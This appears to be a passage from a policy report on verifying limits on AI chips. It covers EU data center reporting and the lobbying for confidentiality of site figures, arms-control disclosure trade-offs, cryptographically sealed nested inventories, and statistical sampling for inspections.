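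China also has a national computing power platform, which collects data from provincial platforms. Under a 2025 plan, the ministry wants to give publicly available computing resources standard identifiers and connect them, so that users can find and buy spare capacity. The platform is meant for planning and selling capacity, so an operator may have good reason to list what it wants to rent out but less reason to list what it keeps for itself, which would interest an inspectorate most.

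The Chinese and American measures are easy to convert if both sides use 16-bit speeds. One exaflop then equals 16 million TPP, and the American threshold for remote access is 0.75 exaflops. The conversion fails for chips such as the B300, whose TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. A joint register would avoid this problem if it recorded the model and number of chips and let each side calculate the computing power. However, firms would then have to reveal their mix of suppliers.

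## How do firms and states weigh secrecy against detection?

The European Union already requires data center operators to report on individual sites, although the purpose is to save energy. Firms could comment on a draft of the scheme, and the comments that are public show how they respond when a government asks for this kind of detail.

### What European data centers report

The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kW, about as much as four of the example operator's racks. Each data center's operator reports annually on the site's owner, municipality and opening date, its IT power and floor area, and its energy and water use. The operator also reports measures of server capacity, storage and data traffic.

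Operators must file a separate report for each data center, which may occupy one building or several at a single location. A campus can contain more than one data center, so the example operator would file at least two reports, and more if it treated each campus as several data centers.

The reports don't include the number of AI chips. An authority that knew the chip type could estimate the number from the IT power, but the measure of server capacity would help less. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, pointed out that the standard test behind the server capacity measure doesn't capture accelerators, which include AI chips.

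The reported power is also an average over the year. If the example operator removed ten racks from a campus for three months, the average would fall by about 0.3 MW out of 130 MW, or 0.25%, which an inspectorate would probably not notice.

Some operators of colocation data centers can't fill in the whole form themselves, because customers install their own servers in rented space and may not want to disclose what they have. The regulation lets these operators collect figures from customers anonymously. In the first two years, it also let them report computing capacity for only part of the floor, as long as they stated the percentage covered. The same allowance in a compute agreement would leave a large gap. If a tenant occupying one of the example operator's eight halls refused to cooperate, the operator could truthfully report 87.5% coverage and leave out 18,000 chips.

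### How the site figures became confidential

The 2023 directive behind the regulation makes data centers' environmental figures public, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. *The first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme*, a European Commission draft from December 2023, proposed a database that would show the public only totals for each country and for the whole EU. But the draft didn't declare the figures for individual sites confidential, so competitors or campaigners might have obtained them through freedom of information requests.

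DIGITALEUROPE warned of this in January 2024 and proposed a paragraph to prevent it. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft submitted an identical paragraph. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* adds that Video Games Europe also lobbied for the change.

Article 5(5) of the final regulation follows Microsoft's proposal almost word for word, as AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows by setting the two texts side by side. The article requires the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual data centers confidential and to treat it as affecting the commercial interests of owners and operators. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its own proposal. That is true of publication by country, but the blanket protection against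 information requests was new.

The industry also objected to particular figures, including the number of racks, which the draft had asked for. DIGITALEUROPE argued that competitors could use the rack count to work out a firm's hardware and services, especially in combination with other figures. The example operator's rack count alone reveals little, but dividing its 260 MW by its 2,000 racks gives 130 kW per rack, which points to 72-chip Blackwell racks. The final regulation doesn't ask for the number of racks.

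DIGITALEUROPE didn't get everything it wanted. The Commission left out its request that authorities erase each site's figures within two years. In a compute agreement, erasure would be a serious concession, because inspectors may need old reports to detect a slow loss or to check an operator's explanation of a discrepancy. Two of the association's members, Danfoss and Siemens, which sell cooling and power equipment, opposed its request to drop certain indicators.

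### What secrecy achieved

The Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures, according to Schmidt and Joyner's sources. Even with the confidentiality clause, only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026. The Commission considered 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable, so it had good figures for perhaps 29% of eligible sites. It is unclear whether publishing the figures would have reduced reporting further, because the scheme has never operated without the clause.

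Missing reports hinder detection more than the confidentiality clause does. The Commission sees all the figures that sites report, and each member state sees those for its own territory. The clause excludes outsiders, such as researchers who might otherwise compare a site's reported power with satellite images. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities to keep the site figures confidential and said the Commission had so far refused all requests for them.

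Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, thinks authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to delete it, as Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. In response to the original investigation, Microsoft said it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps toward it "while protecting confidential business information".

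The lawyers' argument wouldn't apply directly to a chip count, which isn't environmental information. It would apply more easily to a site's energy use, from which a competitor could estimate the number of chips.

In March 2026, the European Commission's draft *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) kept the clause but made an exception for the information on a new public label for each site. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that the draft also dropped the data traffic figures and made reporting easier for colocation operators. The label's two main grades rate energy and water use relative to the energy used by the computing equipment, so a 10 MW site can have the same grades as a 130 MW one.

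A revised draft in July required operators to measure the computing equipment's energy use at each rack, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Operators would still report only a total, but an inspector could ask to see the rack-level readings.

The Commission published *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on September 21. The Parliament and the Council of member states then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times in *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in August 2027. Meanwhile, AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the lobby group Bitkom have cited the confidentiality clause in asking Germany to treat site data as a business secret.

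### What companies hide in their accounts

A firm may ask for larger accounting units to hide a customer from competitors or to hide a loss from inspectors. If it merged two halls in its declaration, the declaration would look the same in either case. Accounting researchers have studied a similar choice in company accounts.

American listed companies report separate results for their main lines of business, called segments. A company might merge a very profitable segment with others so that competitors don't notice the profits and enter the market. Economists call the harm from competitors a proprietary cost. Managers might also merge a poorly performing segment with others so that shareholders don't notice their mistakes. The harm they fear here is an agency cost, because it comes from a conflict between managers and shareholders.

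Berger and Hann (2007), in *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure*, used a change in the American rules on segment reporting in the late 1990s. The old standard defined segments by industry and gave managers wide discretion. The new one required companies to report the segments managers used internally. Companies had to restate earlier results under the new standard, so Berger and Hann could compare two descriptions of the same business in the same year. Segments that appeared only in the restated accounts had previously been hidden.

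The hidden segments should have had unusually high profits if managers mainly feared competitors, and unusually low profits if they mainly feared shareholders. The evidence supported the shareholder explanation and was mixed on the competitor one.

In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) used confidential US Census Bureau data on individual plants to get a more independent view of which operations companies were combining in their accounts. They grouped each company's plants by industry and checked whether each group appeared separately in the published accounts. Companies were more likely to combine a group with others if reporting it separately would have had high proprietary or agency costs, and if the rules left them more discretion. Both kinds of cost mattered for companies that published several segments. For companies that published only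 one, the researchers found no evidence that managers were hiding problems from shareholders.

An inspectorate should therefore expect a mixture of motives. But these studies can't show how many operators would divert chips, because they cover companies that merged profit figures, often within the rules, and hiding a disappointing division is different from hiding a treaty violation. A data center operator might also want to hide something embarrassing but innocent, such as a hall full of idle chips.

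The findings on discretion apply more directly. If an agreement lets each operator choose its accounting units, some will choose units that hide what they would rather not explain. An agreement could instead copy the American standard and use the units by which managers run the business. If the example operator's managers receive monthly figures for each hall, it would declare by hall. The operator could make its internal reports less detailed to avoid this, but its managers would then have less information for running the data centers.

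### The inequality two states have to satisfy

Governments face a similar problem to firms, except that a disclosure might help another country attack them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states often keep building weapons, even when both sides could save money by agreeing to build fewer, because the transparency needed to show that nobody is cheating would threaten the security of the state being monitored.

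Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases support the theory but can't prove it, because states usually have several reasons for failing to agree.

The argument reduces to two conditions. Suppose a state gains G from successful cheating and loses C if the inspectorate catches it, which happens with probability D. Honesty is the better choice if the expected gain from cheating is no larger than the expected loss:

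(1 − D) × G ≤ D × C, which means D ≥ G ÷ (G + C)

The second condition is that the harm from disclosure, L, doesn't exceed the value of the agreement, V:

L ≤ V

More detailed declarations usually raise both the chance of detecting diversion and the loss from disclosing confidential information. The two states can reach an agreement only if some level of detail makes that chance high enough and that loss low enough for both of them.

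Suppose that two states each have a region like the example operator's, and the agreement is worth 4 points to each. A state that cheats gains 6 points if it succeeds and loses the 4 points if it is caught. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 60%. The next table uses the earlier detection rates for a loss of 1,000 chips from one hall, and its figures for harm are invented.

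| Declared by | Chance of detection | Harm from disclosure | Can the states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 15–55% | 0.5 | No, because cheating pays |
| Campus | 35–80% | 1 | Only if the halls' recording errors are mostly independent |
| Hall | Over 99.9% | 3 | Yes |
| Rack | Nearly 100% | 6 | No, because the harm exceeds 4 |
| Chip | Nearly 100% | 7 | No, because the harm exceeds 4 |

Declaring by hall satisfies both conditions. But if one state gets more accurate missiles and could use hall totals to choose targets, the harm to the other from declaring by hall might rise from 3 to 5. Only campus totals would then be acceptable. If the halls' errors also tended to be in the same direction, campus totals would detect the loss only 35% of the time, and no level of detail would satisfy both conditions. Better records could make agreement possible again by raising the chance of detection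 at the campus level, without further disclosure.

The harm from a declaration depends only on what it reveals that rivals don't already know. The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which each side could count by satellite. Satellite images already show the rough size of most big data center campuses, so declaring a campus's total compute may do little extra harm.

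AI chips are harder to control than missiles. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that cooperation depends partly on whether inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the economy and the armed forces use it. Inspectors need more information when the uses look alike, and that information exposes more when the technology is widely used. AI chips pose both problems because the same data centre can serve shoppers, banks and soldiers.

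### What states want to hide

States have the strongest reason to hide sites that do classified work. The Commission's 2026 drafts require no reporting from operators of data centers that exclusively support defense or civil protection. There is a precedent in the nuclear protocol the United States has had in force since 2009, under which it accepted wider IAEA inspections but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance.

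Such an exemption would be dangerous in a compute agreement. If the example operator leased one hall to an intelligence agency, the exemption would leave 18,000 chips uncounted. As calculated earlier, about 12,900 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A campus total that included the hall would count the chips without showing which building the agency used. But a rival would still want to verify the total, and inspectors couldn't do that without some way of counting the chips in the classified hall.

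The boundary of an exemption would also be hard to draw. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so military and commercial work can depend on the same companies. The European wording avoids part of the problem by exempting only sites with no other purpose.

A second reason for secrecy is fear of attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could deter each other from seeking control through superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. A government that took this threat seriously would worry that a list of halls and their chips would show a rival which halls to attack first. Declaring the location of a large campus would add less risk, because a rival probably knows it already.

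Iraq's leaders had similar fears about inspections. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that UN inspectors would have shown Iran where it could do the most damage. He was a prisoner by then and had a reason to excuse himself, but his explanation closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. Iraq had little left to hide from inspectors looking for banned weapons, but its government still thought that proving this would be dangerous.

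States also doubt that an inspectorate can keep secrets, sometimes with good reason. The *Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence services had used UN inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN agency's knowledge. A confidentiality rule doesn't help much against an inspector who secretly works for someone else. This doubt increases the harm in the inequality at every level of detail, especially the finest, where a single leaked file contains the most information.

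### Detail from a rival, vagueness for oneself

Each state would like its rival to declare chip by chip while it declares only a national total. A common rule would affect the two states differently if one had many more chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States in March 2025, and 15% in China.

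The weaker side may prefer to stay vague about how weak it is. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, explained in *China and Nuclear Transparency* (2003) that uncertainty about how many nuclear weapons China had helped a small force deter a stronger enemy, because the enemy could never be sure of destroying all of it. Uncertainty about chips wouldn't protect them from attack in quite the same way, but it could keep a rival from learning how well export controls were working.

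Chip records would be particularly awkward for China. The serial number of an American chip could lead investigators to the dealer who smuggled it, so a complete list would help the United States close the routes that supply Chinese firms. A total for each hall wouldn't reveal smuggling unless it listed the chips by type and included models that nobody could have imported legally. An amnesty for old purchases might make finer records more acceptable, but it would somewhat weaken the credibility of export controls.

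The United States and China have already disagreed over whether transparency or equal arsenals should come first in nuclear arms control. In 2020, the American envoy Marshall Billingslea accused China of hiding its nuclear buildup behind a "Great Wall of secrecy". A month later, the Chinese arms control official Fu Cong said that China would gladly join talks if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. A similar disagreement over chips seems likely, though the side with more chips would also have more sites to expose.

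China and the United States have both shown that they distrust outside control over AI. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI. The two countries have since agreed to talks, but neither has said how much detail it would agree to disclose about its own chips.

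### Where a firm and its government disagree

Companies may want a different level of detail than their own governments do. No government has yet negotiated such a declaration, so the comparison below is an inference from the motives described above.

| Information | What the operator probably prefers | What its government probably prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A hall leased to one AI developer | A campus total that hides the customer | A hall total, if the rival has to give one too |
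| The size of a new campus | Publicity, if it attracts investors and customers | A figure for the inspectorate only |
| Chips rented to foreign customers | One total for all customers | A figure for each customer, to enforce export controls |
| Chips working for an intelligence agency | Whatever protects the contract | No separate figure, and perhaps no figure at all |

The conflict is clearest in the first row. If the United States and China exchanged totals for every hall, the American government would gain the information, while American cloud companies would bear the risk of leaks. The government might consider the exchange worthwhile even if a company lost a contract worth billions of dollars. It could make the exchange more acceptable by promising to compensate companies for leaks.

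In the second row, the company may want more openness than the government. Some developers advertise the size of their clusters, which helps them recruit staff and raise money. Publishing a total for a campus would do them little harm, but officials who worry about sabotage might not want it made public.

Firms would have most influence while officials were still drafting an agreement, because a government could overrule them once it had signed. Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE proposed their paragraph within weeks of the first European draft, and it was in the final text about three months after that draft. The American drug industry objected to the biological protocol while it was still being negotiated, and the US government rejected the whole text.

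## How would accounts nested at several levels work?

Nested accounts might be acceptable to both a cloud company that wants to declare only a campus total and a government that wants hall totals. These accounts are kept at several levels at once, and the totals of the smaller units must add up to the total of the larger one. The example operator would write a record for every chip but hand over almost everything sealed with cryptographic commitments. At first, the inspectorate could read only the regional total.

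| Level | Number of records | What the inspectorate receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 144,000 | One short string that fixes all of them |
| Rack | 2,000 | Sealed totals |
| Data hall | 8 | Sealed totals |
| Campus | 2 | Sealed totals |
| Cloud region | 1 | The figure 144,000 |

When hardware moved, the operator would make matching entries in the accounts at both ends. From time to time, inspectors would pick a few chip records at random, have the operator open them, and check on site that the chips were there.

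### Sealing the chip records

A chip record would give the chip's serial number, model, hall, rack and slot, and whether it was working or away for repair. The operator would seal the record with a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing even one character of the text produces a completely different string. Nobody can practically recover the text from the string, or find two texts that give the same string.

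A rival could still easily guess a bare record from its hash. The region has only 144,000 slots, so a rival who knew a chip's serial number could calculate the hash for every slot and see which one matched. The operator therefore adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until the record is opened.

The operator can build a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, and hand over one hash instead of 144,000. A computer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any record later would change the root. The example operator's tree would have 18 levels: seven to join the chips in a rack, eight for the racks in a hall, two for the halls on a campus and one for the two campuses. To prove that a record was in the tree, the operator shows the record and 18 hashes,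 one from each level, and the inspectorate checks that they produce the same root. The 18 hashes reveal nothing about the contents of the other records.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a declaration of this kind for North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the outset, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would first hand over only the root, then open the record of one site at a time as the talks progressed.

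Their tree has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map grid of the country, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. Most would contain a sealed statement that nothing is there, so the size of the tree doesn't reveal the number of sites. The example operator could write a record for every slot, including empty ones, so that nobody could tell from the tree how full a hall was.

Philippe and colleagues also divide each site's record into layers. The outer layer might contain the type of site, its coordinates, and the hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads. For a chip, the outer layer could contain the serial number and slot, and the inner layer the customer and the network connections. Inspectors might never need to see the inner layer.

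Glaser and Philippe (2017) had already explored such a system for limits on warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. In the North Korean plan, the country would eventually open every record, but the example operator would keep most of its records sealed permanently, so its totals would have to be useful while sealed.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

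A hash tree can't show that totals are correct, because you can't add two hashes to get the hash of the sum. Designers of financial audits have worked on this problem for cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold customers' money and sometimes collapse without warning. An exchange may want to prove that it owns at least as much as it owes without publishing any customer's balance. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reviews the methods.

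In an early design by Maxwell and Todd, every point in the tree holds a hash and the sum of the balances below it. Customers can check that the tree includes their own balances and follow the sums up to the root, but they also see the sums of neighboring branches. If the example operator used this design, opening one chip record would reveal the total for one neighboring hall, the combined total for the campus's other two halls, and the total for the other campus.

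A later scheme called Provisions uses Pedersen commitments, which keep the numbers hidden but still allow anyone to add them. To seal a number x, the operator picks a random number r and calculates

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are fixed public values in a number system in which nobody can practically work back to the exponents. Multiplying two seals adds what is inside them:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

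The operator seals the totals of its eight halls, and the inspectorate multiplies the eight seals together. The operator then reveals the regional total, 144,000, and the sum of its eight random numbers. If a seal made from these two figures equals the product, the hidden hall totals must add up to 144,000. This works only if nobody knows which power of g equals h, since anyone who did could open a seal to a false number. Rival states would therefore have to generate g and h together.

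An operator whose numbers are hidden could cheat by including a negative one. Suppose an agreement capped the region at 140,000 chips and the operator had 144,000. The operator could add an invented rack containing −4,000 chips, which would bring the total down to 140,000 even though every real hall's account was correct. To prevent this, the operator attaches a range proof to each seal, showing that the hidden number lies between two limits without revealing it. For a rack of 72 chips, the limits might be 0 and 127. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) explains that the upper limit must be large enough for every genuine value but far below the point where the number system wraps around and a huge number acts like a negative one.

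DAPOL+ puts addable seals into a hash tree, so that the exchange publishes only the root. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy* (2021) uses a similar tree for electricity bills. Binance, a large exchange, instead keeps its customers' balances in an ordinary hash tree and publishes a single cryptographic proof that they add up to the stated total. According to Mohamed and Karame, a 32-core computer takes about a minute to produce the proof for 700 customers. At that speed, 144,000 chip records would take about three and a half hours, which is fast enough for a monthly declaration.

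The inspectorate can also subtract sealed numbers by dividing one seal by another. This lets it learn a hall's discrepancy without learning its total. In the earlier example, a hall's books showed 17,910 chips and a count found 17,780. The operator could seal both figures and open only the difference, 130. It could reveal even less by proving only that the difference was below the alarm level, and do the same for the running total of differences over the year to rule out a slow loss.

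### When hardware moves

Suppose the operator moves ten racks from one hall to another. It seals the number 720 twice, once as a departure and once as an arrival, and proves that the two entries are equal by showing that their difference is zero. The inspectorate then subtracts the sealed departure from the first hall's sealed total and adds the sealed arrival to the second's. It learns that hardware moved between the two halls but not how much. If even the fact of a move is sensitive, every hall could submit a sealed departure and a sealed arrival each week, most of them zero.

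If the racks leave the region, their departure has to match an arrival in another operator's accounts or a certificate of destruction, and the regional total visibly changes.

The operator would sign each new declaration and include a hash of the previous one. Philippe and colleagues suggest this for periodic declarations because it commits a state to everything it has already declared. To claim falsely that a rack had left in March rather than June, an operator would have to change every declaration since March, and the inspectorate would already have the roots of those declarations.

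*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies the same idea to individual weapons. Its "Warhead Passport" is a chain of sealed entries that follows one warhead through its life, with rules for movements and changes of status. The other side can periodically challenge the owner to open past entries. The system combines American and Russian families of hash functions, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's mathematics. A Chinese-American register of chips would probably need a similar arrangement.

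### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built nested accounts for AI chips. All the main parts exist in software, and exchanges routinely use some of them, but the published work on AI hardware is about sealing things other than these accounts.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose sealing all the data that enters and leaves a cluster so that an auditor could later ask to see parts of it. They haven't built a demonstration device and expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor beside each AI chip that could combine reports from many chips into one statement, for example that a training run stayed below a limit. That statement would describe what the chips did but wouldn't give their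 number. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or stress-tested.

An inventory should be easier to seal than a record of computations, because a list of 144,000 chips changes slowly and takes up little space. The link between the list and the chips actually in the building is untested.

### Why two levels catch more than one

Nested accounts let an inspectorate test both the hall totals and the regional total. But every extra test raises the overall chance of a false alarm above the 5% assumed earlier. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) gives the same warning about running several statistical procedures at once on nuclear accounts. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the inspectorate has to divide that 5% among its tests.

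The next table leaves out the campus totals for simplicity. It assumes, as before, that each hall's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 200 chips. With nine tests, each has a false-alarm chance of about 0.56%.

| Tests that share the 5% | Alarm level (chips) | 1,000 chips missing from one hall | 2,000 missing, 250 from each hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 931 | 55% | 97% |
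| Eight halls only | 500 for each hall | 99% | 59% |
| All nine: chance that a hall test finds the loss | 508 for each hall | 99% | 56% |
| All nine: chance that the regional test finds it | 1,436 | 22% | 84% |

As shown earlier, hall totals are better for detecting a large loss from one hall. Regional totals are better when a violator takes 250 chips from every hall. Each hall's loss then looks like ordinary carelessness, but the region's doesn't, because the losses add up while the errors partly cancel. If an inspectorate relied on one level, a violator could choose the loss which that level detects less well, and the chance of detection would be only 55% or 59%, depending on the level. With both levels, the chance of detecting either loss is at least 84%.

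A violator could do better by taking fewer chips and spreading the loss. Avenhaus and colleagues show that if someone divides a given loss in the way that is hardest to detect, no procedure guarantees a better chance of detection than a single test of the overall balance. They studied losses spread over time. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, an earlier paper by Avenhaus and Jaech on the same result, also considered losses spread across separate places.

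In the example, ignoring this result makes diversion harder to detect. If the violator takes 125 chips from each of the eight halls, or 1,000 in all, the regional test alone detects the loss 55% of the time. Splitting the same false-alarm allowance between the regional test and eight hall tests lowers the regional test's detection rate to 22%, and all nine tests together detect the loss at most 42% of the time.

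Hall tests are still worth having. Taking chips from eight halls requires access to all eight and probably more accomplices, and inspectors can use a hall alarm to decide where to look. The inspectorate could also divide the 5% false-alarm rate unequally. If it gave half to the regional test and split the rest among the halls, it would still detect the loss of 1,000 chips from one hall about 99% of the time, and its chance of detecting the evenly spread loss of 2,000 would rise to at least 94%. For 1,000 chips spread evenly, the regional test's chance of detection would recover from 22% to 42%.

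### How many records to open

These tests assume that the operator reports its figures honestly, apart from errors, as Avenhaus and colleagues say of their own tests. An operator that had removed 1,000 chips could keep them in its list, pretend to have counted them and seal the result. All the sums would still be correct, so inspectors have to compare some records with the hardware.

The operator must seal its records before anyone knows which ones inspectors will choose, and neither side should control the choice. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a procedure for missile silos. A state promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 silos empty and publishes a hash for each of 200 empty silos. A day before each demonstration, the state takes a random number from a public source, such as a service run by the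 University of Chile or a lottery draw. The number selects two of the hashes. The state reveals the records behind them, then shows one of the two silos to satellites with its door open.

For the example operator, the inspectorate could divide a long random number by 144,000 and use the remainder to select a chip. The notice would have to be much shorter than a day, because moving a server is easier than unloading a missile. The secret number in each record would also need to be longer than the ten digits in Patton and Podvig's printed example, because with 300 silos a modern computer could quickly try all 3 trillion combinations.

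The number of records to open depends on how many chips might be missing:

n = (1 − b^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

- N is the number of records on the list.
- d is the number of records whose hardware is missing.
- b is the acceptable chance of choosing none of those.
- n is the number of records to open.

The formula is derived from the probability that all d missing items escape the sample. The first could be in any of N places on the list, n of which are in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. For the second item, N − 1 replaces N, and so on down to N − d + 1 for the last. Replacing all these figures with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, makes the d factors identical, and setting their product equal to b gives the formula. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IAEA uses this approximation.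 It also gives a simpler version for first estimates, N × (1 − b^(1/d)), which inspectors have worked out on hand-held calculators since the early 1990s. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the IAEA's approximate sample size is never more than three items too large in cases relevant to safeguards.

Suppose 2% of the example operator's hardware is missing, and the inspectorate wants a 95% chance of finding out, so b is 0.05. If it samples racks, N is 2,000 and d is 40:

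n = (1 − 0.05^(1/40)) × (2,000 − 19.5) = 0.0722 × 1,980.5 ≈ 143

If it samples chips, N is 144,000 and d is 2,880:

n = (1 − 0.05^(1/2,880)) × (144,000 − 1,439.5) = 0.00104 × 142,560.5 ≈ 149

The two samples are almost the same size because the sample size needed depends mainly on the fraction missing. But 143 rack records describe 10,296 chips, or 7% of the inventory, while 149 chip records describe 0.1%. Sealed records of individual chips can therefore reveal less than sealed records of racks. The difference is also large for smaller losses.

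| Hardware missing | Rack records to open | Chip records to open |
|---|---|---|
| 40 racks (2,880 chips) | 143 (7% of the inventory) | 149 (0.1%) |
| 18 racks (1,296 chips) | 306 (15%) | 331 (0.2%) |
| 1 rack (72 chips) | 1,900 (95%) | 5,868 (4%) |

Eighteen racks hold roughly the number of chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ operations. A very thorough chip inspection could detect even a single missing rack, which the hall tests would almost never detect.

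The inspectorate could also open fewer records more often. If it checked 18 chips a month, it would have about a 30% chance each month of choosing a missing one, and about a 99% chance over a year if the 2,880 chips stayed missing. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues for such checks in general, because a state that wants its cheating to stay secret has to escape detection every time.

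But one mismatch wouldn't prove a violation. If 1% of an honest operator's chips were not in their recorded locations, a sample of 149 would include at least one of them about 78% of the time. Cankaya notes that a technical mismatch doesn't show what caused it, and recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. For a missing chip, the operator might first open the record of its last movement, then the records for its rack, and the hall's records only if the chip was still missing.

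### What inspectors would see on a visit

The 0.1% figure covers only the records that the operator opens. The 149 chips would be scattered over about 144 racks, roughly 18 in each hall. Inspectors would therefore walk through the whole region and stop at about as many racks as if they had sampled rack records. On the way, they could count the racks in every hall, notice which ones were empty and perhaps recognize a customer's equipment.

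Choosing all 149 chips from two or three racks would avoid most of this, but the sample would then be poor at detecting missing racks. If 40 of the 2,000 racks were missing, an inspector who visited three at random would find a missing one only 6% of the time.

The chip sample does reduce the work inside the racks. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes an industry standard under which the factory burns an identifier into the silicon before packaging. Inspectors can read it by connecting an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. An operator can relabel a package, but it can't give a chip an identifier of its choice without altering the silicon, which is difficult and detectable.

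Reaching the pins would probably mean removing the server and interrupting a customer's work. A chip sample would require this 149 times, whereas fully checking 143 racks would mean reading more than 10,000 chips. If each reading took ten minutes, eight teams working in parallel could finish the chip sample in about three hours.

The operator could use covers and fixed routes, as centrifuge plants do, to hide some of what inspectors would see. Its staff could also bring the chosen servers to a screened room while a camera followed each one from its slot. The inspectors would then see much less of the halls, but they would have to trust the camera. Without such measures, the seals protect hall totals from someone who steals or leaks the inspectorate's files, but not from the inspectors who visit the halls.

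### Chips that appear in no record

Even if every sampled chip is in its slot, the operator may have others that it never recorded. Seals can't rule this out, because they prove only that the records are consistent with each other and haven't changed since the operator sealed them.

A dishonest exchange wants to leave out money it owes, just as a dishonest data center operator wants to leave out chips it owns, but the exchange's customers can check for their own balances and complain if they are missing. This safeguard isn't perfect because, as Mohamed and Karame point out, a customer can secretly agree not to check in return for being paid first. Data centers have no equivalent safeguard, so someone other than the operator has to know that each chip exists, and the manufacturer is best placed to know.

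Cankaya proposes that TSMC put the identifiers of all its AI chips into a hash tree and publish a new root whenever it adds a batch. This would cost almost nothing and wouldn't reveal any identifiers or the size of a batch. Nobody could then erase a chip from TSMC's records unnoticed, even with an accomplice inside the company. It is reasonable to infer that TSMC has kept a complete archive, but this isn't confirmed. Chips from other factories would need their own lists.

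With such a list, an inspectorate could also sample in the opposite direction, by drawing identifiers at random from the factory's records and asking where the chips are. Each owner would answer by opening one sealed record. If 100,000 chips were hidden among the worldwide stock of 20.2 million, the same formula gives about 604 draws for a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them. Some draws would also select chips that their owners had scrapped without a record. If 1% of all chips had been scrapped this way, the sample would include about six of these innocent cases, and the inspectorate would have to trace each one through its past buyers. Cankaya calls where the chips went the harder question, since the factory knows only what it made.

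Inspectors who found a chip in an unfamiliar building could also ask its owner to show that the chip was in the sealed records. Philippe and colleagues include a similar challenge for suspicious sites. The state has to prove whether the site was in its original declaration, and if it wasn't, the site gets a special inspection.

### Chips that appear twice

An operator that has lost chips could fill the gap by listing other chips twice. If 1,440 chips each appeared in two records, a sample of 149 records would have only about a 0.15% chance of containing both records for the same chip. Patton and Podvig open two silo entries instead of one to discourage duplicates, but this would also usually miss duplicates if there were only a few.

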